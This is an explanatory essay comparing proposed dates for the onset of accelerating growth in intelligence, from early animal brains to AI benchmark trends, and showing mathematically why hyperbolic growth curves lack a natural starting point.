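# When did growth in intelligence begin to accelerate? Dating the onset, and what hyperbolic growth models imply about it

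## The dates on offer and the ideas needed to compare them

Intelligence on Earth has grown for hundreds of millions of years, first as animals evolved larger brains, later as human societies stored and passed on knowledge, and most recently in computers. Many writers think this growth has also accelerated, but they disagree about when the acceleration began. Published dates for its start, or onset, range from about 550 million years ago to the spring of 2024.

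The oldest date comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes the past as a series of growth modes, long periods in which some quantity grew at a roughly constant rate. The series starts with the brains of early animals and continues with hunting, farming and industry. Fossil skulls give a much later date: DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, found that the brains of human ancestors began to enlarge quickly about 2.1 million years ago, close to the first known *Homo erectus*. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, concluded from stone tools that by about 600,000 years ago our ancestors relied on cumulative culture, know-how built up over generations beyond what one person could invent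 alone.

Language is another candidate. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places it 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and suggests that human society took on its modern character then. The most recent date, April 2024, comes from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a short analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

Each date depends on the choice of a proxy and a criterion. The proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for intelligence, and the criterion is the rule for picking a date from the proxy's curve.

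| Candidate onset | Writer | Proxy | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early animals, about 550 million years ago | Hanson | Largest animal brain | Start of the oldest growth mode |
| Early *Homo*, about 2.1 million years ago | DeSilva and colleagues | Volume of fossil skulls | Trend line steepens |
| About 600,000 years ago | Paige and Perreault | Steps in making a stone tool | Too complex without cumulative culture |
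| About 50,000 years ago | Roodman | None measured | Language lets ideas spread |
| Farming, about 4700 BC | Hanson | World output | Farming becomes the largest part |
| Industry, 1903 or 2020 | Hanson | World output | Industry becomes the largest part |
| Industry, 1820 to 1913 | Roodman | World output | Output outruns the earlier trend |
| The 2020s (April 2024) | Epoch AI | Index of AI test scores | Trend line steepens |

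The language row is the only one not based on a data series. Roodman starts his own figures in 10,000 BCE and cites language as a reason not to start a growth curve much earlier. He argues that before language, an improvement to the hand axe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

Many of these dates can be true together, since brain volume may turn upward at one time and tool-making at another, but some conflict. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson rejects the idea of a revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago and predicts that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. Studies that use the same proxy can also disagree. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) also used skull volumes, but found two separate periods of brain growth, one starting 2.0 million years ago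 and the other about 0.7 million years ago, with a long standstill between them.

Hanson's two dates for industry show how much the criterion and the model can matter when the data stay the same. He gets 1903 by adding the growth modes together, but that version needs an extra mode, taking over in 1730, which he struggles to interpret. He gets 2020 with a formula that lets one mode blend gradually into the next. He prefers this second version, which puts the midpoint of the industrial transition 20 years after he last revised the paper, in 2000.

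### Proxies for intelligence

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) points out that acceleration always means growth in some quantity, and lists the quantities writers have had in mind, including intelligence itself, computing power per dollar, economic output, energy flow per unit of mass and the spacing of historical milestones. Intelligence is the hardest of these to plot, because there is no test that an extinct ape, a medieval city and a language model could all take, and so no single scale from primates to machines. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates "real" intelligence, which people would recognise intuitively, from "numerical" intelligence, a measure such as an IQ score. Every date in the table is based on a numerical measure or on no measurement at all.

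A number can also mislead readers about the size of a change. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The essay *General capability* uses this example to criticize plots of AI progress that treat the units on the vertical axis as having a fixed meaning. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. As with IQ, a rise from 115 to 130 on the index is not necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100.

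This matters for acceleration because a change of scale can turn steady growth into accelerating growth. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises roughly in a straight line. Plotted in hours, the same progress is a steepening curve. Percentage growth is meaningful for task length in hours and brain volume in cubic centimetres because both have a true zero, but it means very little for an index score, which doesn't.

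The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, revised its test set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because some older models scored lower on the new set and some recent ones scored higher.

Economic proxies differ in a similar way. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) starts from the observation that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years. Total world output rose a great deal over the same period. Hanson gives the usual explanation that new productive abilities mostly fed more people at near-subsistence level instead of making each person richer. Living standards therefore show almost no growth before industry, while total output also shows the growth that came with farming.

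Proxies differ in whose intelligence they track. Skull volume bears on the ability of an individual brain, while tools and output bear on the accumulated ability of a society, which can rise while brains stay the same. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* distinguishes culture, the habits that many animals learn from one another, from cumulative culture, which produces behaviour that no individual could invent alone. Brains and societies may even move in opposite directions. World output grew over the last 3,000 years, yet DeSilva and colleagues report that human brains shrank within that period, and suggest that people came to rely less on their own brains as groups stored and shared more knowledge. Other researchers dispute that brains shrank.

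The ability of machines is another quantity. Hutter warns that a computer that runs twice as fast may only do the same thinking in half the time, so rapid growth in computing power is not by itself growth in intelligence. Joining brains, societies and machines into one long curve therefore requires an argument as well as data. Hanson, for example, lists brain size beside world output for reference but notes that the two are not directly comparable.

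### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional growth per unit of time, such as 2% a year. Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, so its growth rate falls. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so its growth rate is constant. In superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

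| Type | Values at equal steps of time | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 | 25%, falling to 12.5% |
| Exponential | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3, 36.6 | Always 25% |
| Superexponential, not hyperbolic | 12, 15, 19.5, 26.3, 36.9, 53.4 | 25%, rising by 5 points a step |
| Hyperbolic | 12, 15, 20, 30, 60, infinite | 25%, 33%, 50%, 100%, infinite |

All four series begin with 12 and 15, so the first two values can't distinguish them. At the third value, the exponential and the milder superexponential series still differ by less than one. The errors in archaeological and ancient population figures are far larger than that.

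A single equation covers the exponential and hyperbolic cases:

growth rate = s × x^B

Here x is the size of the quantity, s is a positive constant that scales the growth rate, and the exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Some authors write this equation as dx/dt = k × x^r. Dividing both sides by x turns the left side into the growth rate, so their r equals 1 + B.

The exponent's effect is easiest to see in the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Suppose x starts at 1 and s is 2% a year. If B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on x, so it stays at 2% a year and every doubling takes about 35 years.

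With B = 1, the growth rate is 2% at size 1, 4% at size 2 and 8% at size 4. Solving the equation gives a doubling time of 1/(2 × s × x), so the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... = 50. Year 50 is the singularity date, which is a property of the fitted curve and not a forecast that anything real will become infinite. A smaller exponent delays this date but does not remove it. With B = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 29 years, each later one is about 30% shorter than the last, and the curve reaches infinity after 100 years.

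World output has not grown at one constant rate. Hanson estimates that it doubled about every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. It is still unclear whether those figures come from one curve with B above 0, or from several periods with B = 0 and a jump in the growth rate between them. There is an onset to look for only if there were jumps, because the growth rate of a pure hyperbola rises everywhere along it, which leaves no natural starting point.

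### Three senses of "onset"

People who ask when acceleration started may want to know when growth began, when the growth rate began to rise, or when the rise became noticeable. These dates can be very far apart, and the table contains a mix of all three.

The date for early animals marks when growth began, not when it accelerated. It is the point at which animals first become plentiful in the fossil record. Hanson estimates that the largest animal brain doubled about 16 times in 550 million years, or roughly once every 34 million years, which is steady exponential growth without acceleration.

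The date for early *Homo* marks a change in the growth rate. The slopes that DeSilva and colleagues fitted imply that brain volume was growing at a rate that would double it in about ten million years before the change, and in less than one million years after it. About 1.5 million years ago, growth slowed to a rate that would double brain volume in roughly 1.6 million years. So growth accelerated once, but its rate did not keep rising.

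An important event need not change the growth rate. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson argues that most big changes are just part of the growth mode already under way, and that no more than five causes have raised the rate. A threshold can also be crossed without any acceleration. The 600,000-year date rests mainly on a threshold, the point at which tool-making became more complex than anything people could manage without cumulative culture. The claim that the pace changed is additional. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports that tool-making sequences had 4 to 7 steps in the period before that date and 5 to 18 after it.

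A rise in growth can go unnoticed for thousands of years, as in the case of farming. Suppose that farming began as one thousandth of world output and doubled every 860 years, while hunting barely grew. Farming would need ten doublings, or about 8,600 years, to match hunting. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of the two sectors' growth rates, weighted by size, so it would start to rise slowly as soon as farming existed and would be halfway to the farming rate when the sectors were equal. Hanson's criterion uses that moment of equality, which he labels "mid-transition". He puts it at 4700 BC, although on his account growth had been accelerating since about 100,000 years ago.

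The AI figures raise the same issue on a scale of months. Epoch AI reports that its index rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Its April 2024 date comes from applying a different method to the same index. In both cases, the pace changes once, from one steady rate to a faster one. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that a single break is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

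How the graph is drawn also affects what an observer notices. On ordinary axes, Roodman's series for world output since 10,000 BCE looks like a hockey stick, flat for most of its length and then almost vertical, with a "knee" where it seems to turn upward. When he plots the same numbers on axes where equal distances represent equal ratios, with time counted back from 2047, they fall close to a straight line. The knee disappears, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". He based his dates for industry on a statistical test rather than on either graph. He fitted a model to the data up to each point and measured how surprising the next figure was. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above 90% of the model's simulated paths.

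## Does a hyperbolic curve have a starting point?

A pure hyperbola has no natural starting point because it speeds up everywhere, even if it seems to turn sharply upward on an ordinary chart. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, Nielsen (2017) tried to date the start of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of heavy human impact on the planet, and concluded that it can't be dated mathematically.

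### Nielsen's straight line

Nielsen writes the simple hyperbola (B = 1) as

S = 1/(a − kt)

where S is the size of the growing quantity, t is the year, and a and k are positive constants. Turning both sides upside down gives

1/S = a − kt

which is a straight line that falls by k every year. It reaches zero in the year t* = a/k, the singularity date, when S becomes infinite. Nielsen argues that a take-off would bend this line, and an undisturbed straight line has no bend in it. The flat part and the steep part of the original curve are the same line.

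The doubling time gives the same answer. Since a = kt*, we can also write the formula as S = 1/(k(t* − t)), so the size doubles whenever the time remaining until t* halves. Starting from year t, the next doubling therefore takes (t* − t)/2 years. This doubling time shortens by six months every year, in both the Stone Age and the twentieth century.

Nielsen illustrates this with a curve where a = 7.061, k = 0.003398 and S is in billions, which puts t* at about 2078. (His fit to world population uses slightly different constants.) In the year 1000, S is 0.27 billion and takes about 540 years to double. The doubling time falls to about 490 years in 1100 and about 40 in 2000. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so it rises smoothly from 0.09% a year in 1000 to 1.3% in 2000.

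Other values of B change the numbers but not the conclusion. The quantity that falls in a straight line over time is then S^(−B), and each doubling of S uses up a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−B), of the time remaining. That share is half when B = 1 and about 32% when B = 0.55.

More fundamentally, the equation dS/dt = kS² gives no starting date because its only constant, k, is a rate per billion per year. Converting k into a number of years requires choosing a number of billions. The curve's position fixes t*, but any other special date requires a second scale from outside the equation, such as the height of a chart, the length of a human life or the speed of some other process.

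*The World Population Singularity*, a post on Allen Downey's blog, credits a historical event with something the hyperbolic formula already contains. It fits world population since 10,000 BCE with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2100. The curve's doubling time falls in a straight line, from about 8,000 years in 10,000 BCE to 1,455 years in year 0. (These figures are longer than Nielsen's formula would give because they assume the growth rate stays constant during each doubling.) Downey attributes the fall to the arrival of farming, which he says put population on the path to a singularity. Farming may well have done so, but the fitted curve is not evidence for it, because the same formula gives a falling doubling time before farming too. Downey notes that the fit is worse before 4000 BCE, and that misfit could be evidence of a change.

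Nielsen makes a similar leap in the other direction when he argues that, if the line stays straight, one mechanism must have driven growth throughout. He uses this against the economist Oded Galor, whose Unified Growth Theory divides economic history into three regimes. His conclusion does not follow, because a good fit does not identify a cause. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical paper on world output, that Hanson's exponential growth modes would also end in a singularity if ever faster modes kept succeeding one another. Several mechanisms in succession could therefore follow much the same path as a single hyperbola. Nielsen's demonstration that a hyperbola has no onset does not establish that historical growth had none.

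### The "knee of the curve"

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the knee as a way to talk about onset. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and says that the pace of technological change was then beginning to reach it. He illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water and returns a few weeks later, after seven doublings, to find the lake covered. But when the owner is surprised depends on the size of the lake. If it were a thousand times larger, the same pads would need another ten doublings to cover it.

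The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected that the knee depends on how the chart is drawn. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he plotted the same exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

A hyperbola has the same problem, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Take a square chart with linear axes, H billion high and W years wide. A natural place for the knee is the point where the plotted line climbs at 45 degrees, which on a hyperbola is also where it bends most sharply. The slope of the curve is kS², or 1/(k(t* − t)²), and the line climbs at 45 degrees where this equals H/W. The knee therefore lies √(W/(kH)) years before t*. On a chart 6 billion high, that is √(W/(6k)). Nielsen's example curve gives these dates:

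| Width of chart | Knee | Size at the knee | Doubling time at the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years | 1311 | 0.38 billion | 384 years |
| 2,000 years | 1765 | 0.94 billion | 157 years |
| 500 years | 1921 | 1.88 billion | 78 years |

A historian using the chart that covers the longest period would look for causes in the Middle Ages, while one using the chart that covers the shortest would look at the aftermath of the First World War. Printing the 2,000-year chart twice as wide as it is tall also moves its knee from 1765 to the 1850s.

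Software can find a knee without relying on anyone's eye, but the result still depends on the range of data plotted. *PyelogP* (2026), a program for analysing how clay compresses under load, uses an algorithm called Kneedle. Kneedle rescales the curve to fit a square of side 1, then picks the point where the curve's slope equals that of a straight line between its two ends. On a hyperbola, that is always the point where the size is the geometric mean of the first and last values plotted (the square root of their product), so starting the data earlier gives an earlier knee.

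Researchers who use satellites to date the start of the growing season face a similar difficulty. They often model the greening of vegetation as an S-curve and look for the point where its curvature changes fastest. Jin (2026), in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, shows that changing the scales of the axes can move this point from about 9% of the curve's final height to about 3%. The paper also gives an alternative that doesn't depend on the scales, the peak of the curve's third derivative. This works for an S-curve, but a hyperbola's third derivative has no peak because it rises all the way to t*.

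The knee also moves as time passes. Kevin Kelly makes this point about exponential growth in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium. When the chart is extended by a decade, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge. A hyperbola behaves in much the same way. Someone who charted the previous 2,000 years of Nielsen's example curve in 1784, when it stood at 1 billion, would put the knee in 1311, while someone who did so in 2029, when it stood at 6 billion, would put it in 1765.

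Kurzweil (2006) concedes in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but says it becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform society. His example is the early internet. Growth from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers mattered to a few thousand scientists, while growth from 10 million to 20 million a decade later had profound consequences, although both were a single doubling. It is reasonable to care about this, but it defines the knee by size, and a quantity can reach a given size without accelerating.

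Modis tried to define the knee by giving it a fixed reference point. He holds that every real-world exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which has a ceiling, so the knee can be stated as a percentage of that ceiling. His 2006 examples range from 3% to 28%. For world population, the knee is at 28% if the population explosion began around 1950, but at 8% if it began in the middle of the seventeenth century, as some historians hold. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) narrowed the range to between 7% and 13%. The upper figure has a mathematical basis, because at 13% of the ceiling the matching exponential is 15% above the S-curve, a gap he thinks most readers would call significant.

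However, his method cannot date an onset of acceleration. It requires knowing the height of the ceiling, which is difficult while growth is still close to exponential. The percentage growth rate of his S-curve is also highest at the beginning and falls from then on, and the slowdown becomes visible at the 13% mark.

### Criteria that do give a date

The simplest remedy is to choose a **growth-rate threshold** and ask when growth reached it. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the growth rate reaches any chosen value g 1/g years before t*. Nielsen's example curve passes 0.1% a year in 1078 and 1% in 1978. If the threshold is doubling within a lifetime, the date is 1938 for a 70-year life and 1998 for a 40-year life. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reserves the term "explosive growth" for growth in world output of more than 30% a year. The example curve reaches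 that rate about three years before it goes to infinity.

Such thresholds are not misleading as long as the writer states the number, and they suit questions about how people experience change. But they measure speed rather than acceleration, so steady growth of 2% a year passes the lifetime test at every date.

**A break in the line 1/S.** Nielsen's test can also produce a date. In *The Postulate of the Three Regimes of Economic Growth Contradicted by Data* (2016), he wrote that a take-off should appear as a clear downward bend in the reciprocal values. Such a bend means that k has increased, so growth at any given size is faster than before. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), he found two straight lines, with a transition to slower growth between 500 BC and AD 500. His 2017 paper, which goes back two million years, also has a transition to faster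 growth between 46,000 and 27,000 BC, so by his rule population growth did speed up once.

The test assumes that B is exactly 1. If the true exponent is larger, the line steepens throughout and can look like a take-off. If it is smaller, the line flattens and can hide one. The reciprocal scale also compresses recent history. A population of 4 million, a common estimate for 10,000 BCE, has a reciprocal of 250 when S is in billions, while 1 billion people, the population around 1800, has a reciprocal of 1. Everything since 1800 therefore occupies the bottom 0.4% of a chart that starts in 10,000 BCE. Nielsen says that departures from a straight line are easy to notice, but a large change in the industrial period would be invisible unless the analyst magnified that part of the chart.

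A statistical test can show whether B exceeds 0, its value under exponential growth. For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He reports that the economist Michael Kremer had earlier found 1.22 for population up to 1960. These results are strong evidence against a single constant growth rate over the whole period. But they don't date the onset of acceleration, because B has no units of time. As *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, explains, replaying human history a thousand times faster would give the same estimate of B.

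To date the onset, an analyst would have to repeat the test on separate periods and find the earliest one in which B is clearly positive. The data are poorly suited to this. Roodman's series has 36 points, and the first two are 5,000 years apart, so the answer would depend partly on when the record becomes dense enough to test. Roodman also simulated 10,000 histories with a known B and estimated it from the full set of points. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's. Estimates from shorter periods would be less precise. A positive B also doesn't establish hyperbolic growth, since a few sudden jumps between constant growth rates can make B positive too.

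**The closing of a feedback loop.** An onset can also be a change in what causes growth. The Metaculus essay gives a model for AI, in which x is the output of AI systems and f is the human effort and money that go into improving them. While AI cannot replace human researchers, progress depends on f alone:

dx/dt = r × f^(1 + B)

Here r is a constant that sets the time scale. Once AI can do the researchers' work, x joins f on the right-hand side:

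dx/dt = r × (x + f)^(1 + B)

AI's output now speeds up its own growth, which it did not do before. The essay uses a number ρ that rises from 0 to 1 as AI takes over more of the work. If f stays fixed and x is large, growth becomes hyperbolic once ρ exceeds 1/(1 + B). With B = 0.5, this happens at ρ = 2/3, well before AI fully replaces people.

This criterion comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask what started the acceleration, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing the mechanism as well as the curve. The essay describes estimating the path of ρ as infeasible with the data its author could gather. The loop could also close some time before the growth rate visibly changed.

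### The crossover from baseline growth

The last criterion adds a slower, older kind of growth to the hyperbola and asks when the hyperbolic part overtook it. The simplest equation is

dx/dt = ax + bx²

Here a is the baseline growth rate (not the a in Nielsen's formula), and b corresponds to his k. Dividing by x gives a growth rate of a + bx. When x is small, growth is close to exponential at rate a. The hyperbolic term bx reaches the baseline rate when x = a/b, and the total growth rate is then twice the baseline.

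The time left until the singularity date follows in three steps.

1. Let u = 1/x. The equation becomes du/dt = −au − b, so the quantity u + b/a shrinks exponentially at rate a.
2. At the crossover x = a/b, so u = b/a and the shrinking quantity equals 2b/a.
3. At the singularity date x is infinite, so u = 0 and the shrinking quantity equals b/a, which is half as much.

A quantity that shrinks at rate a takes (ln 2)/a years to halve. Baseline growth alone would double x in the same time. The singularity therefore comes exactly one baseline doubling time after the crossover, whatever the value of b.

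Hanson's estimated doubling times, 230,000 years for hunting and 860 years for farming, can serve as two possible baselines. The onset falls 230,000 years before t* with the hunting baseline and 860 years before t* with the farming baseline, or in 1218 if t* is 2078. These figures illustrate the formula and are not published estimates of when acceleration began.

| Growth rate, as a multiple of the baseline | Size, as a multiple of a/b | Years before t*, 230,000-year baseline | Years before t*, 860-year baseline |
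|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 920,000 | 3,440 |
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 460,000 | 1,720 |
| 2 (crossover) | 1 | 230,000 | 860 |
| 3.4 | 2.4 | 115,000 | 430 |
| 14.9 | 13.9 | 23,000 | 86 |

The crossover still involves a conventional threshold. If the onset is the date when growth was first 10% above the baseline, it falls about 3,000 years before t* with farming as the baseline and about 800,000 years before t* with hunting. But the choice of threshold no longer depends on how anyone draws a chart, because the equation now contains its own time scale. The choice of baseline matters far more, since it moves the onset by a factor of more than 250, so anyone who uses this criterion has to say what was growing before and how fast.

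The exponent matters as well. Roodman's model without its random shocks has the same form for any B:

dx/dt = s × x^(1 + B) + δx

where δ is the baseline rate. The same derivation then puts the crossover 1/B baseline doubling times before t*. With his estimate of B = 0.55, the 860 years become about 1,560, and the 230,000 years become about 418,000.

Roodman also allows δ to be negative, so that without reinvestment the quantity would decay, the way buildings crumble and skills die out. The equation then has a true threshold, a critical size below which the quantity shrinks towards zero and above which it grows without limit in finite time. He shows how sharp such a threshold can be in a larger model with technology, capital, population and human capital. Population starts at 1 and the other three start at the same small value. If that value is 0.03117, the economy stays almost still for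 a very long time and then explodes around 1800, but if it is 0.03107, the economy never escapes poverty.

In the one-variable equation, a quantity below the critical size can grow past it only with an outside push, such as a lucky run of discoveries or a better climate. The onset would be the date of that push.

### List of onset criteria

The last column applies each criterion to Nielsen's example curve, which is a pure hyperbola with t* in 2078.

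| Criterion | Onset date | What it assumes | Result on a pure hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | The plotted curve seems to turn upward | A choice of axes and of dates to plot | 1311, 1765 or 1921, depending on the chart |
| Growth-rate threshold | Growth first reaches a chosen speed | A speed that matters for some stated reason | 1938, for doubling within 70 years |
| Break in the line 1/S | The line bends downward | B = 1, and early data good enough to show a bend | No date |
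| Test that B exceeds 0 | Start of the earliest stretch in which B is clearly positive | Enough data in every stretch, and a model of the errors | No date, since B = 1 throughout |
| Feedback loop | The quantity begins to speed up its own growth | Knowledge of the mechanism | No date, since the loop is always closed |
| Crossover | Hyperbolic growth overtakes the baseline | A known baseline growth rate | No date until someone adds a baseline; 1218 with an 860-year one |

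## Models of what could set acceleration going

In feedback models, growth accelerates because a quantity grows faster as it gets larger. Only some of these models have a natural starting point for the acceleration, such as when the feedback loop first became complete or when gains first exceeded losses.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known model links population to invention. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines two older ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When incomes rise above subsistence, the population grows until they fall back to it. The second is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Everyone can benefit from their ideas, because an invention costs the same however many people use it.

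The hyperbola follows in five steps.

1. Output is A × p^(1 − c), where A is the level of technology, p is population and c is land's share of output. The supply of land never changes, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Dividing by p gives an income per person of A/p^c.
2. Population settles where this income equals the subsistence level y, so p = (A/y)^(1/c).
3. Since y is constant, population grows 1/c times as fast as technology.
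4. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Technology's growth rate is therefore g × p, where g is the contribution of one person.
5. Combining steps 3 and 4, population's growth rate is (g/c) × p.

This is the simple hyperbola, B = 1, with g/c in place of Nielsen's constant k. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of c, which means population grows three times as fast as technology. On Nielsen's example curve, a billion people would then improve technology by about 0.11% a year and grow in number by 0.34%. Four million people would grow in number by only 0.0014% a year, although each person was just as inventive.

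The onset has to be the date when the assumptions behind these equations became true, because nothing in the equations themselves marks a beginning. Farming, for instance, is one more rise in A, which lets more people live on the same land. For the assumptions to hold, people had to be able to pass ideas on beyond their own descendants, and their numbers had to depend on what they knew. Roodman's argument about hand axes before language concerns the first of these conditions.

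The population that matters is everyone who can exchange ideas, which may be far more people than live in one country. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could draw on the inventions of at least as many people. Contact between isolated peoples could therefore cause a sudden acceleration that the smooth equation omits. If two such peoples were equal in size and had been inventing different things, contact would double the flow of new ideas to each.

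One objection to Kremer's model is that some very populous countries, such as China and India, went through long periods of low inventiveness. Kremer allows that richer people may invent more, so crowding could make a country less inventive by making it poorer. But in his model, population grows because technology has improved, and income stays at subsistence throughout, so over thousands of years larger populations still produce more inventions.

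The economist Charles Jones raised a more serious doubt about step 4, because ideas may get harder to find. He replaced it with dA/dt = g × p × A^φ, where φ = 1 gives back the original assumption and a lower φ makes progress harder as technology advances. Working through the same steps gives

B = 1 − c × (1 − φ)

If φ = 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. B is then two thirds when c is one third, so growth still accelerates. For B to fall to zero, φ would have to be −2, meaning that every doubling of technology cut each person's contribution to a quarter. The acceleration is thus fairly robust to ideas getting harder to find, as long as population keeps responding to technology. When population stops responding, this feedback ends. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a steady n% a year, the growth rate of technology then settles at n/(1 −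 φ)% a year.

### A critical population for culture

In Kremer's model, people never lose a technology once they have invented it. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) begins with the Tasmanians, who apparently did lose some. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

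In Henrich's model, N people all try to copy whoever is best at a skill, such as making nets. Henrich assumes that most end up worse than the person they copied, because watching an expert reveals only part of what the expert knows. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the person to copy next. The group improves only if its luckiest learners make up for the typical loss, which is more likely in a larger group because more people are trying. If copies were as good as the original on average, even a tiny group would keep improving.

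The critical size follows from the distribution he chose for the results of copying, a Gumbel distribution, which has one peak and a long upper tail. Let d be the distance from the expert's skill down to the most common result, and let w measure the spread. The best of N learners is then, on average, w × ln N above the group's mean, and the next generation's mean is d − 0.577w below that best learner. (The 0.577 appears because the mean of a Gumbel distribution lies slightly above its peak.) From one generation to the next,

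change in mean skill = w × (ln N + 0.577) − d

The change is zero at a critical population of

N* = e^(d/w − 0.577)

A skill that is hard to copy has a large d compared with w, and N* rises steeply with that ratio. These ratios are only illustrations:

| Difficulty of copying (d/w) | Critical population | A group of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | Improves |
| 7 | 616 | Improves |
| 9 | 4,550 | Gets worse |

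The same group can therefore get better at simple skills while losing complex ones, as *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, also emphasises. This fits the Tasmanian record, where some basic stone-working improved as other tools disappeared. Archaeologists disagree about how well the idea fits the evidence elsewhere.

In this model, accumulation starts when N passes N*. This is a real threshold that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but each skill has its own, so a growing society would pass many of them over a long period. It could also fall back below them. Since N counts people who learn from one another, better contact between groups could take them over a threshold even if the total population did not grow.

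While N stays constant, mean skill rises by the same amount each generation, so growth is linear. For growth to accelerate, skill must also increase population, as it does in Kremer's model. Suppose that each extra unit of skill multiplies output by the same factor, and that population adjusts to keep income at subsistence. Population's growth rate then becomes proportional to ln(N/N*). It is zero at the critical size N*, positive above it, and negative below it, where losing skills shrinks the population and a smaller population loses more skills.

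Hyperbolic growth requires feedback from skills to population, but even this closed loop does not produce it. Increasing the population from 10 to 100 times the critical size only doubles the growth rate, whereas in Kremer's equation the same increase would multiply it by ten. This is because Kremer adds up everyone's inventions, while in Henrich's model only the best copy counts, and the best copy in a group ten times larger is only slightly better.

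### New things from old combinations

Another family of models is about the ideas themselves. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Inventors reach it by combining existing things, and each success adds to what others can combine. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) studies the equation for this process and its connection to hyperbolic growth.

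In its simplest form, M is the number of things that exist and q is the share of all their possible combinations that succeed at each step:

M at the next step = M + q × (2^M − 1)

The term in brackets counts the combinations, including single items. Three things have 7 combinations, ten have 1,023 and twenty have more than a million. Suppose q is one in a million and M starts at 10. The first addition takes about 700 steps, the second about 350 and the third about 175. Getting from 10 to 20 takes about 1,400 steps, half of them for the first addition. Once M reaches 20, its values at the next few steps are roughly 21, 23, 33 and 8,500, then a number with more than 2,500 digits.

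The waiting times were halving from the first addition onward, so no outside event triggers the surge. Bellina and colleagues show that if time is continuous, the rate at which new things appear follows a simple hyperbola. The apparent turning point is then another knee, a place where the curve seems to bend sharply although the process behind it hasn't changed.

In continuous time, M in this example would reach infinity after about 1,409 steps. With separate steps, it never does, because each step adds a finite number to a finite number. Bellina and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of evolutionary and historical milestones, for which the continuous version breaks down around 2058 but the stepwise version still predicts a milestone in about 2065. They consider real systems closer to the stepwise version, and conclude that a fitted singularity date gives practically no information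 about when growth will hit a limit.

The length of a step gives the model a time scale, which a pure hyperbola lacks. In the example, additions begin to arrive faster than one per step when M is about 20, and the two versions separate soon afterwards. That moment could count as a kind of onset, but only if a step corresponds to something real, such as the time needed to try out a combination.

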